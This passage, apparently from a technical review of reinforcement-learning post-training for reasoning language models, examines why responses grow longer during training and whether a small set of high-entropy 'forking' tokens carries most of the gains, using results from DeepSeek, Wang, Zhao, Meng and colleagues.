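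This works only if the model already produces both kinds of response, since training just changes how common they are. R1-Zero plausibly met that condition. DeepSeek reports that its base model's pretraining data included a large amount of reasoning text, including web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models.

It is harder to show that longer responses succeeded more often in R1-Zero's training. The comparison has to be between responses to the same question, because harder questions get responses that are longer and more often wrong. On 366 competition problems from 2024, the finished R1 model averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens, with fewer than 7,000 on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. R1 uses more tokens on harder problems, but these figures don't show whether a shorter attempt at the same problem would have failed.

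DeepSeek also compares R1 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't write long reasoning. On the same problems, GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens on average, while R1 solved 61.8%. A majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers barely helped, even though it used more tokens in total than one R1 response. Extra tokens are therefore more useful within one line of reasoning than in separate attempts, at least for these two models. The models differ in much more than length, so the comparison can't measure how much of R1's lead comes from longer reasoning.

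### Growth on questions the model already solves

Success does not seem to be the only cause, because responses also get longer on questions the model already answers correctly. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at questions for which every response in the group was correct at the start of training. Average length rose on these questions even though they provide no learning signal under GRPO. It also rose on similar test questions, which are never used for updates.

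Wu and colleagues then tracked words such as "however" and "wait", which often introduce a new stretch of reasoning. During training, these words became more frequent and responses grew longer on both easy and hard test problems. The growth was larger on the hard problems, defined as those the model solved less than 60% of the time. Wu and colleagues argue that because the same weights handle both kinds of problem, rewarding the model for checking and reconsidering on hard problems also makes it do more of this on easy ones, where the extra checks tend to lengthen its responses too.

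The rise on test questions is good evidence that the habit spreads. It is weaker evidence that the habit spreads through these particular words, since longer responses contain more words of every kind. Some of these particular words, such as "however", are also typical forking tokens, and responses got longer when Wang and colleagues trained only on forking tokens.

This explanation covers how longer responses spread to easy questions, but not why the model started writing longer responses. It could have learned to do so from hard questions on which long reasoning succeeds, or from wrong responses that were punished too lightly because of their length. Wu and colleagues define GRPO with the length division, so their runs can't rule out the second source. They also found that responses to the same easy questions got longer under supervised fine-tuning, which has no rewards or advantages. A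 model can therefore give longer answers to easy questions simply because it has learned a longer style elsewhere.

### Caps, penalties and runs that get shorter

When a response reaches the length cap, it usually has no final answer, so the checker marks it wrong and training discourages responses of that length. Suppose long responses would succeed 60% of the time without a cap, and short ones succeed 50% of the time. If the cap cuts off half of the long responses, their success rate drops to 30%, and each round of training multiplies the odds of a long response by 0.6 instead of 1.2. This effect may explain why R1-Zero's responses lengthened so quickly when DeepSeek doubled the cap.

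DeepSeek suggests that the way PPO usually penalizes drift from the reference model may also keep responses from getting longer, but does not present this as a measured effect. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, so it accumulates over the response. If the penalty is 0.0001 per token, a response of 1,000 tokens loses 0.1 and one of 10,000 loses 1, the full reward for a correct answer. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead.

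Responses often get shorter when training starts from a model whose responses are very long. Wu and colleagues began with three Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, and capped responses during training at about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. They also added a method called Dynamic Outlier Truncation, which applies only when all 32 responses to a question are correct. It cuts off any response that runs past three standard deviations above the group's average length. If the average is 1,000 tokens and the standard deviation is 300, a response of 2,200 tokens is cut to 1,900 and probably loses its final answer.

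The method affects only about 0.5% of responses, but the training signal is strong. A single failure among 32 responses gets an advantage of −5.6, while the other 31 get +0.18 each. The table shows the models' accuracy (in percent) and response length (in tokens) before and after training. The limit in these tests was 32,768 tokens per response.

| Model | Training cap | AIME 2024, accuracy | AIME 2024, length | MATH500, accuracy | MATH500, length |
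|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | *before training* | 30.0 | 15,498 | 84.0 | 5,483 |
| | 4,000 | 43.1 | 3,342 | 89.2 | 1,249 |
| | 8,000 | 52.2 | 5,151 | 89.9 | 1,423 |
| 7B | *before training* | 55.1 | 13,088 | 92.2 | 4,026 |
| | 4,000 | 54.8 | 2,958 | 93.4 | 1,008 |
| | 8,000 | 62.6 | 4,903 | 94.3 | 1,293 |
| 32B | *before training* | 72.4 | 10,299 | 94.3 | 3,557 |
| | 4,000 | 65.3 | 2,622 | 94.5 | 861 |
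| | 8,000 | 73.2 | 4,151 | 95.0 | 1,369 |

With the higher cap, all three models became more accurate while using less than half as many tokens. Much of the length they started with was therefore unnecessary. With the tighter cap, accuracy was 8 to 9 points lower on AIME than with the higher one, but less than 1 point lower on the easier MATH500, so hard problems benefit from room for longer reasoning.

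The cap and the truncation both push towards shorter responses, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes. Responses can also get shorter without truncation. For a 7B model that Wu and colleagues list as trained with DAPO, response length on AIME 2024 fell from 13,088 to 9,983 tokens, while accuracy rose from 55.1% to 57.6%.

As a side effect, the truncation made policy entropy fall quickly, even with clip-higher, as the model became almost certain about when to use words such as "wait". Wu and colleagues added KL-Cov to slow the fall.

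Length penalties in the reward have a more mixed record. LC-R1, which compares each response's length with the others in its group, cut the 7B model's AIME responses to 7,580 tokens, but accuracy fell from 55.1% to 48.5%. Wu and colleagues argue that such penalties conflict with accuracy. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make this worse. If all the responses to a question are correct, only length distinguishes their rewards, and the division rescales those differences to a standard deviation of one. A penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens then has the same effect as one a hundred times larger, so the size of the penalty matters only when some responses are wrong.

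Longer reasoning may help less outside mathematics. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about sounds, speech and music. They note that accurate perception is enough for some of these questions, and that extra reasoning raises the risk of invented details. If short responses are correct as often as long ones, a reward for correctness does not favor longer responses.

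Their own reward also gave credit for the reasoning, which another model checked against a list of criteria. This created a new incentive for length, because a longer text can satisfy more criteria. They countered it with a reward term of $1-|o|/L$, where $|o|$ is the length of the reasoning and $L$ is a fixed reference length. They report that reasoning length stabilized, avoiding both "degenerate collapse and unbounded growth".

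### How much each explanation covers

When responses get longer as accuracy rises, the best explanation is that longer reasoning is more successful. Liu and colleagues still saw length and reward rise together after they corrected the objective, and the parity experiments show how quickly this can happen. If this explanation is right, responses should get shorter when a length cap or an easier task removes the advantage of long ones.

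Dividing by response length better explains why responses, especially wrong ones, keep getting longer after accuracy has levelled off. The evidence comes from models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and from a correction that changed two things at once, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown. Responses to easy questions get longer mostly because of what the model learns on other questions, whichever cause lengthens the responses to those.

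There is no reliable way to divide R1-Zero's growth among these causes, because DeepSeek published one long run with no matching run under a different objective, and part of the increase followed a change in the cap. Newer models' responses may not keep getting longer during training. Wu and colleagues' 2026 runs started from models that already wrote more than 10,000 tokens on AIME problems, and accuracy improved as responses got shorter.

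## Do a few uncertain tokens carry the gains?

Policy entropy and response length are averages over whole responses, so they don't show where in a response training has its effect. Wang and colleagues concluded that the most uncertain fifth of tokens drives nearly all of the improvement in reasoning. Their main evidence is a set of training runs in which only those tokens contributed to the update. These runs matched ordinary training at 8 billion parameters and beat it at 14 and 32 billion. This is good evidence that uncertain tokens supply enough signal to learn from, but weaker evidence that the other tokens don't matter. In a later repeat of the experiment, the outcome depended on how the tokens were selected.

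### Which positions are uncertain

About half of the tokens in Qwen3-8B's AIME answers had an entropy below 0.01 nats, while the top 20% had at least 0.672 nats. If the model had only two tokens to choose from, an entropy of 0.01 would mean picking one of them about 99.9% of the time, and 0.672 would mean a 60/40 split. Wang and colleagues attribute this uneven distribution of entropy to pretraining and the need for fluent text, because most tokens only continue a familiar word or phrase.

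Token entropy has a similar distribution in other mathematical data. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the most uncertain 0.5% of tokens in two large sets of worked solutions had an entropy of at least about 1.55 nats in one set and 1.60 in the other, equivalent to a choice among nearly five equally likely options. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) reports that about 25% of tokens in its training rollouts were high-entropy. In those rollouts, confident tokens had almost the same entropy distribution in correct and wrong responses, while very uncertain tokens were more common in wrong ones.

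Wang and colleagues averaged the entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times, then listed the 100 tokens with the highest averages and the 100 with the lowest. The high list includes connecting words such as "however" and words that set up a problem, such as "assume", "given" and "define". The low list includes word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. Most tokens fall between these extremes and partly serve both functions, linking steps of reasoning and completing words or phrases already begun.

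The idea that a few tokens determine the course of a text predates this study. Bigelow and colleagues had already identified forking tokens by sampling many continuations from different points in a response. Lin and colleagues used resampling to locate "critical tokens" in wrong solutions, and showed that replacing them could change the result. Vassoyan and colleagues described critical tokens as decision points where models are prone to error, and relaxed the penalty for drifting from the reference model at those points to encourage exploration. Wang and colleagues added a criterion that takes much less compute. Entropy comes directly from the model's output probabilities, so finding the tokens doesn't require generating extra continuations.

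### Do these positions affect the answer?

Uncertainty alone doesn't make a choice important, since a model may be uncertain between two wordings of the same step. Wang and colleagues therefore varied the sampling temperature separately at uncertain positions, those with entropy above 0.672 nats, and at all others. Lowering the temperature at uncertain positions reduced AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at uncertain positions improved the scores, while raising it elsewhere worsened results and could make the model write nonsense.

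Part of this contrast follows from how temperature changes a distribution. The table shows the probabilities of two tokens at a near-certain position and at an uncertain one.

| Temperature | Near-certain position | Uncertain position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.99% / 0.01% | 69% / 31% |
| 1 | 99% / 1% | 60% / 40% |
| 2 | 91% / 9% | 55% / 45% |

Doubling the temperature makes the unlikely token nine times as common at the near-certain position, and about four fifths of all positions fall below the threshold, so this change is almost certain to do harm. Halving the temperature there has almost no effect because the model nearly always picks the likelier token anyway. Accuracy fell when the model picked the likeliest token more often at uncertain positions, which is more informative. Some variation in those choices evidently helps, although the test doesn't show which choices matter.

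*EP-GRPO* (2026) used a cruder intervention. It took a GRPO-trained model's correct solutions to 2,460 problems and replaced 5% of the tokens in each with random alternatives. Replacing the most uncertain tokens reduced accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as replacing the least uncertain ones. The paper suggests that a model can often repair a broken formula from the surrounding text, but has more trouble recovering once its reasoning has gone in the wrong direction.

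Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a more direct measurement in *CreditFilter*. They stopped responses from Qwen3-8B-Base at selected positions, tried several next tokens, and completed the response repeatedly from each one to estimate the position's *forking value*, the variance in the chance of success across the possible next tokens. If two equally likely tokens lead to success 80% and 40% of the time, the forking value is 0.04. If both lead to success 60% of the time, it is zero, however uncertain the model is about the next token.

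The top 20% of positions by entropy held 68% of the total forking value in correct responses and 63% in wrong ones, so uncertain positions matter far out of proportion to their number. The other 80% of positions held about a third of the total, and a token can be decisive even when the model is fairly sure of it.

### How training changes the pattern

The most uncertain token positions mostly stay the same during training. Wang and colleagues used the final model from their 14-billion-parameter run to generate 16 responses to every question in six benchmarks. They then measured token entropy on the same text with each earlier checkpoint. The table shows what share of each checkpoint's top 20% of positions by entropy were also in the base model's top 20%.

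| Training step | Overlap with the base model |
|---|---|
| 16 | 98.9% |
| 112 | 98.7% |
| 160 | 93.0% |
| 800 | 93.0% |
| 864 | 87.5% |
| 1,360 | 86.7% |

More than four fifths of the decline took place in two drops, between steps 112 and 160 and between steps 800 and 864. The paper calls the decline gradual and doesn't explain these drops.

The high overlap may also reflect the text as much as the training. Any competent model has low entropy when finishing a half-written word and higher entropy when beginning a new sentence. Computing token entropy on the same responses with an unrelated model would show how much overlap to expect from any competent model, and how much of the 86.7% is specific to the base model.

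The claim that training mostly changes entropy where it was already high comes from the same run. Wang and colleagues sorted positions into bands by their entropy in the base model and found that, on average, the higher the starting entropy, the more it rose. Entropy rose because the run used DAPO, whose raised clipping limit can prevent entropy collapse. One sentence in the paper conflicts with this finding by describing the fluctuations during training as shrinking from the lowest entropy percentile to the highest. That sentence probably has the direction reversed, since the caption of the band chart and the paper's conclusion both contradict it.

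In the practitioner's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports a small test that measured changes in token probability instead of entropy. It compared Qwen3-14B before and after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The original model wrote the first 64 tokens of its answer to each of 32 problems, always choosing its most likely token, and both models then scored these 2,048 tokens. The 10% of positions with the highest entropy accounted for 70.3% of the total change in log-probability, and the top half accounted for 99.8%. The rank correlation between a token's entropy and the size of its change was 0.95. Verma concludes that reinforcement learning "edits almost only fork tokens".

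Much of that concentration would appear even if training shifted logits equally at every position. A small rise in a token's logit raises its log-probability in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If the logit rises by 0.1, the log-probability rises by about 0.039 when $p$ is 0.6 but by only 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.999, a ratio of about 400. Equal shifts would therefore also produce a high rank correlation. Entropy also changes far less for a given logit shift at near-certain positions. Comparing the logits before and after training would show whether they changed more at uncertain positions.

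Concentrated change also doesn't show that training went well. The checkpoint in this test gained 2.1 points in pass@1 on a set of 30 problems of the kind it had trained on, but its accuracy on AIME in the model's long-reasoning mode fell from 45.8% to 22.2%. Changes at the same uncertain positions could have produced both the gain and the loss.

### Training on the most uncertain fifth

Wang and colleagues tested the importance of forking tokens by removing every other token from the update. Their objective is the one used in DAPO with an extra factor:

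$$J=\frac{1}{\sum_i L_i}\sum_i\sum_t \mathbb{I}[H_{i,t}\ge\tau]\,\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A_i\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the token's entropy $H_{i,t}$ reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't. Each batch gets its own threshold, set so that 20% of its tokens pass, and the other 80% contribute no gradient. The model still generates complete responses, and the checker still marks the final answers.

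They trained each of three Qwen3 base models twice on the 17,000 math problems from the DAPO project, once with all tokens and once with this mask. Accuracy is in percent, averaged over 16 responses per question, and length is in tokens.

| | 8B, all tokens | 8B, top 20% | 14B, all tokens | 14B, top 20% | 32B, all tokens | 32B, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 33.3 | 34.6 | 45.2 | 50.4 | 55.8 | 63.5 |
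| AIME 2025 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 38.1 | 42.9 | 45.6 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 | 89.2 | 89.7 | 92.2 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 94.9 |
| Average of six benchmarks | 53.7 | 54.2 | 61.4 | 64.4 | 66.6 | 70.7 |
| Average length | 4,022 | 5,508 | 4,752 | 7,628 | 5,849 | 7,227 |

On AIME 2025, the mask added 11.04 points at 32 billion parameters, 4.79 at 14 billion and 0.83 at 8 billion. Wang and colleagues see a trend toward larger gains in larger models and suggest that the smallest one lacks the capacity to benefit from extra exploration. Three sizes with one pair of runs each are weak evidence for a trend. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems, so 11 points is between three and four problems. The mask did improve the 32-billion-parameter model's scores on all six benchmarks, but by only 0.1 points on Minerva and 0.5 on MATH500, where ordinary training had already reached 94.4%.

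The mask also helped on programming questions, although the training data were mostly mathematical. With a 32-billion-parameter model, training on either the top 10% or the top 20% of tokens by entropy beat ordinary DAPO on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.

The exact fraction of tokens kept matters little within limits. At 8 billion parameters, keeping 10%, 20% or 50% gave similar accuracy. Compared with keeping 20%, the two larger models did slightly worse with 10% and clearly worse with all tokens. Entropy stayed highest with 20% at every model size, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that this fraction allows the most exploration.

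When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on only the *bottom* 80% of tokens, accuracy dropped substantially and entropy ended much lower, even though four times as many tokens contributed as in the top 20%. Confident tokens are therefore a poor source of signal when used alone. Part of the damage may come from the loss of entropy, because updates on tokens that are already likely give the model few alternatives to learn from.

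The evidence outside the Qwen family is weak, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B solved only about 1% of the training problems and often repeated itself, so they first had to train it on 10,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. They then used the remaining 7,398 problems for reinforcement learning. The model trained with the mask still scored higher than the one trained without it, but both scored so low on AIME 2024 that they call the result less convincing.

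### How much the mask removes

Leaving out 80% of the tokens sounds drastic, but those tokens would have contributed relatively little. When the model samples a token with probability $p$, the update changes its logit in proportion to $1-p$. Averaged over all the tokens the model might sample at a position, the size of this push is

$$\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)=1-\sum_j p_j^2$$

The result is also the probability that two independent draws of the next token would differ. It is 0.5 when two tokens each have probability 0.5 and 0.002 when one token has probability 0.999, so the update is 250 times as strong at the uncertain position.

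Zhao and colleagues measured this quantity in Qwen3-8B-Base after sorting the tokens of each response from highest to lowest entropy. It halved about every 11% of the tokens in correct responses and every 15.5% in wrong ones. At those rates, the top fifth of tokens receives about 71% of the total push in correct responses and 60% in wrong ones. The mask would then discard 80% of the tokens but only 30% to 40% of the push on the logits, which makes the success of the masked runs less surprising. This is a rough estimate for the start of training, and a push on the logits isn't the same as a change in the weights.

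The estimate doesn't explain why accuracy would rise. If the discarded updates were just small, removing them should leave accuracy about the same, as it did in the 8-billion-parameter model. An improvement of several points means either that the updates were hurting accuracy or that removing them changed something else.

The mask also can't confine the effects of training to the selected positions. All positions share the same weights, so an update computed at "however" shifts the predictions inside the next formula too. A different choice at a fork changes the text that follows, including its low-entropy tokens. The experiment controls where the gradient comes from, but the gain in accuracy may depend on changes anywhere in the response. The result supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion that forking tokens drive nearly all of the gain in the sense that those tokens supply the learning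 signal, but it doesn't show that only the model's choices at those positions improved.

### Longer responses as a rival explanation

The masked models wrote longer responses, by an average of 1,486 tokens at 8 billion parameters, 2,876 at 14 billion and 1,378 at 32 billion. Longer reasoning can itself raise accuracy on hard problems, so some of the improvement may come from length.

Longer responses probably don't explain all of the gains, because the model whose responses grew least improved most. Responses grew by 37% at 8 billion parameters, where average accuracy rose by half a point; by 61% at 14 billion, where it rose by 3.0 points; and by only 24% at 32 billion, where it rose by 4.1 points. But the largest model clearly benefited from having room to write more. When Wang and colleagues raised its length limit from 20,480 to 29,696 tokens and continued training, its score on AIME 2024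 rose from 63.5% to 68.1%.

Zhao and colleagues suggest why training only on uncertain tokens lengthens responses. The model is usually confident about the tokens that conclude an argument and put the answer in a box. Ordinary training reinforces these tokens in every correct response, which makes the model more likely to finish. Masking these tokens removes that reinforcement, so the model continues reasoning. When they repeated the masked training, 10.9% of responses to AIME 2024 reached the length limit without an answer, compared with 4.6% under ordinary DAPO.

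Selecting tokens doesn't always make responses longer. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, keep tokens whose probability is moderate for the entropy at their position, and drop the very predictable and very surprising ones. They report accuracy 2 to 3 points higher than GRPO's on three Qwen2.5 models, with shorter responses. Because their rule differs from the entropy mask, these results don't show how the mask would perform at equal length. Testing that would require comparing masked and unmasked models on the same problems under the same token budgets.

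### Repeating the experiment

Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the mask for 400 steps on the same problem set. One run used the script that Wang and colleagues had released. Two others used Zhao and colleagues' own DAPO setup, one selecting the top 20% of tokens across the whole batch of responses and the other selecting the top 20% within each response. The scores are percentages averaged over the last three checkpoints.

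| | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, all tokens | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| Top 20%, released script | 82.7 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Top 20% of the batch, own setup | 74.1 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Top 20% of each response, own setup | 82.5 | 32.2 | 26.3 |

With the released script, the mask raised scores by about 6 points on both AIME sets, more than Wang and colleagues had found at this model size. In the other setup, training with the mask did worse than ordinary training on all three benchmarks when the cutoff was set across the whole batch. Setting the cutoff within each response restored the gains, but more than a fifth of the AIME responses then ran out of tokens before giving an answer.

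Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a batch-wide cut selecting more tokens from some responses than from others. Suppose two responses have 1,000 tokens each, and of their 400 most uncertain tokens, 350 come from a rambling wrong response and 50 from a confident correct one. The update then uses seven times as many tokens from the wrong response as from the correct one. A cut within each response would select 200 from each. This explanation may also help reconcile the two batch-based results. Wang and colleagues describe their threshold as applying to a batch or a "micro-batch", the small portion that a processor handles at once. If a micro-batch holds only a few responses, the cut is closer to one made within each response.

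Chance could account for some of these differences, because each masked result comes from a single run. Over three runs with different orderings of the training problems, ordinary DAPO had a standard deviation of 10.7 points on MATH500, 5.0 on AIME 2024 and 3.2 on AIME 2025. The 8.9-point loss on MATH500 is less than one standard deviation, and the AIME gains from the released script are between one and two.

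The natural control for the mask is a random selection of tokens, which tests whether uncertainty matters or any smaller set would work as well. Zhao and colleagues ran a version of this control with their method, CreditFilter, which uses every token but gives the most uncertain ones the most weight. Ranking the tokens by entropy gave 87.6% on MATH500, 33.8% on AIME 2024 and 27.7% on AIME 2025. Ranking them randomly gave 84.9%, 25.5% and 21.7%. Reversing the entropy ranking, so that the least uncertain tokens had the most weight, lowered the scores to 69.4%, 17.6% and 11.9%, and entropy collapsed to 0.01 nats.

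These runs are the best evidence that a token's uncertainty helps show where the learning signal is. But each is a single run, and the team behind them has a competing method. The largest model tested has 8 billion parameters, so the runs can't confirm the 11-point gain at 32 billion.

Other groups agree that uncertain tokens deserve more weight but object to discarding the rest. *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) adjusts each token's reward smoothly according to entropy, and reports better results than the mask in every configuration it tried. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) trains on both kinds of token together but constrains them differently, to preserve the base model's knowledge while letting it explore new reasoning. These comparisons come from the groups that proposed the methods, so they are weak evidence about which method is best.

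The importance of uncertain tokens may also change during training. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) separates an early stage, when accuracy climbs quickly, from a later plateau. In the early stage, entropy fell most at tokens unrelated to the task, as the model stopped producing garbled text, mixed languages and badly formatted answers. Learning did not concentrate on a small set of uncertain tokens with large gradients until the plateau, after most of the gain in accuracy.

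## Is high entropy the right mark of a decisive token?

Experiments from 2026 separately measured where a model is uncertain about the next token, where training changes its prediction, and where a different token would change the final answer. They found only partial overlap, although work on forking tokens often treats the three as a single property.

### Uncertain, changed and consequential

Suppose a model is asked how many positive integers below 100 are multiples of 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, but six numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. The table gives made-up probabilities for two possible tokens at each of four positions in a solution. The fourth column shows how often the response reaches the correct answer after each token. Entropy and divergence are in nats.

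| Position | Base model | Trained model | Correct answer follows | Base entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening word: "First" / "Let's" | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 24% / 24% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Sign after "33 + 19": "=" / "−" | 95% / 5% | 10% / 90% | 20% / 90% | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Size of the overlap: "6" / "7" | 99% / 1% | 99% / 1% | 91% / 0% | 0.06 | 0 |
| Closing word: "Therefore" / "Thus" | 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 98% / 98% | 0.33 | 0.37 |

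The opening word is the most uncertain token and has no effect on the answer. The sign after "33 + 19" strongly affects the answer, but the base model usually gets it wrong, and its entropy there is only 0.20 nats, far below the 0.672 cutoff for the top fifth of tokens by entropy in Qwen3-8B's answers. A wrong overlap makes the answer wrong, although neither model is uncertain about the overlap and training hasn't changed it. Training has reversed the model's preference at the closing word, with no effect on accuracy.

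### How much training changes

To find out where training changes a model's predictions, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. One used DAPO. The other came from SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe that restricts updates more tightly. The trained models answered AIME problems, and at every position in their responses the team computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two next-token distributions:

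$$D_{\text{JS}}=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{RL}}\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(\pi_{\text{base}}+\pi_{\text{RL}})$$

The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and log 2, or about 0.69 nats, when they have no tokens in common.

On AIME 2024, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. SimpleRL changed fewer positions and also improved the model less, raising accuracy from 8.2% to 25.5%, while DAPO raised it to 44.8%. The pattern was similar in smaller Qwen models and in Mistral-Small-24B.

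These percentages depend partly on how the team measured divergence. They sampled with a top-p setting of 0.7, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 70% probability, and compared the distributions after this cut. If the base model gives a token 72% and the trained model gives it 99%, the cut leaves only that token in both, and the divergence is zero. Without the cut it would be about 0.09 nats. The cut can also exaggerate a change. If the trained model instead gives the token 65%, the cut keeps a second token in that model's distribution, and the divergence rises to about 0.14 nats. The team repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions and again found that most positions had barely changed.

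The comparison also uses text that the trained model wrote. Once a response contains "now subtract the numbers counted twice", the base model will probably continue it in the same way, even if it would never have written that sentence itself. Two models can therefore agree at 98% of positions and still produce very different solutions when each writes its own.

### Changes where the base model was confident

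Positions with little divergence mostly had low entropy, as one would expect if training leaves confident predictions alone. But under DAPO, positions with a divergence above 0.1 ranged from low to high base entropy, so training also changed some predictions that the base model had been confident about. Under SimpleRL, the changed positions were more concentrated at high entropy.

Clip-higher seems to account for part of this difference. Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO twice on the same data, once with an upper clipping limit of 0.28 and once with 0.2. The higher limit changed more positions, and a larger share of them had low base entropy. Raising the limit mainly lets unlikely tokens gain more probability, and where the model is confident, all the alternatives are unlikely.

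Wang and colleagues found that DAPO changed entropy mainly where it was already high. Both findings can be true, because the token probabilities at a position like the closing word in the example can change completely while their entropy stays the same.

The set of most uncertain positions is also more stable during training than the set of changed positions. In Wang and colleagues' run, the most uncertain positions stayed largely the same throughout. Meng and colleagues followed the changed positions in a 7-billion-parameter DAPO run on fixed text, and found that the set's similarity to the final set rose gradually, then sharply near the end. Some of that sharp rise is automatic, because the last checkpoints are nearly the same model as the final one. Still, the base model's entropy alone would not have identified the positions that changed.

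### Existing candidates in a new order

At the changed positions, training mostly promoted tokens that were already likely under the base model. The trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens had a base probability below 1%, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

This is expected, because a token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is rarely sampled and so rarely earns a reward. Meng and colleagues point out that the rare promotions could still matter. If a long response has 400 changed positions, 5% of them is 20 tokens, and their experiments show that fewer than 20 substitutions can change a model's accuracy.

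Supervised fine-tuning changed the same 32-billion-parameter base model far more than DAPO did. The team trained it for five epochs on 42,000 solutions from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Divergence from the base model was higher throughout the response, and the fine-tuned model more often promoted tokens that had been unlikely. The positions that changed were also more concentrated where the base model's entropy was high than they were under DAPO.

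Meng and colleagues conclude that sparse change isn't a general feature of fine-tuning. Their comparison supports this, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning causes the sparsity, because the supervised model learned from another model's writing while the DAPO model learned from its own. Supervised training on the base model's own correct solutions would separate the effect of the training method from that of the training text.

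### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether the changed positions affect accuracy, Meng and colleagues had the base model and the trained model write responses together. In the forward direction, the base model writes, but the trained model supplies the next token wherever the divergence between the two exceeds a threshold. In the reverse direction, the trained model writes, and the base model supplies tokens at the positions where they disagree.

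The table shows how many tokens had to change before accuracy reached roughly the other model's level. The counts leave out cases where the second model chose the same token the first would have written. In the forward SimpleRL test on AIME 2024, for example, the trained model chose 75 tokens per response but changed only 38.

| Test | Trained model | Tokens come from | Tokens changed per response | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
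|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Trained model | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base model | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Trained model | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base model | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Trained model | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base model | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
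| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Trained model | 230 | 6.5% | 5.0% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base model | 181 | 9.9% | 32.0% | under 4.5% |

They also limited the number of substitutions, then let the main model finish alone. Accuracy changed smoothly as the limit rose, and even the first few substitutions had a measurable effect. The gain from training therefore doesn't depend on a single decisive token.

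This is causal evidence, because the experiment changes the tokens and then measures what happens to accuracy. But part of the forward result follows from the design. If the trained model takes over wherever the two models disagree, the pair must behave almost like the trained model. The paper proves a version of this for a threshold $\varepsilon$ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{mix}}\,\|\,P_{\text{RL}})\le \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

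Here $P_{\text{mix}}$ and $P_{\text{RL}}$ are the distributions over whole responses from the pair and from the trained model, and $N_0$ is the number of tokens that the base model chooses. With a threshold of 0.03 and about 900 such tokens, the bound is 27 nats, which is too loose to guarantee much. As the threshold approaches zero, however, the pair becomes identical to the trained model. The surprising result is that so few substitutions were enough.

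The conference version of the paper, by Meng and colleagues, presents the two directions as tests of whether the changed tokens are sufficient and necessary for the gain. A few dozen tokens can evidently be sufficient to pass on the trained model's advantage, but this doesn't mean the base model has only a few dozen simple preferences to learn. The trained model chooses each token by processing the whole response so far with all its changed weights. In the invented example, the minus sign is a single character, but choosing it depends on recognizing that some numbers have been counted twice.

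In the reverse direction, SimpleRL's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell below the base model's 5.3%, even though the base model's tokens were mostly plausible. Inserting one model's tokens into another's reasoning may itself lower accuracy.

Neither direction tests tokens one at a time, so some substitutions may be as harmless as writing "Thus" for "Therefore". Neither direction compares divergence with entropy as a way to choose positions, either. Making the same number of substitutions at the highest-entropy positions would allow that comparison.

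A training experiment in the same paper gives little reason to focus updates on changed positions. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and adjusted each token's advantage by up to 15%, depending on how far its probability had moved in the latest updates. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 45.1% when tokens that had moved a lot got more weight, and to 44.9% when tokens that had moved little got more weight. Since opposite weightings helped almost equally, the gain can't come from favoring the tokens that change most.

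### Two meanings of "decisive"

There is a mathematical reason to expect uncertain tokens to matter. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* shows that a position's entropy is an upper limit on how much the next token can reveal about the outcome:

$$I(\text{next token};\ \text{reward})\le H_t$$

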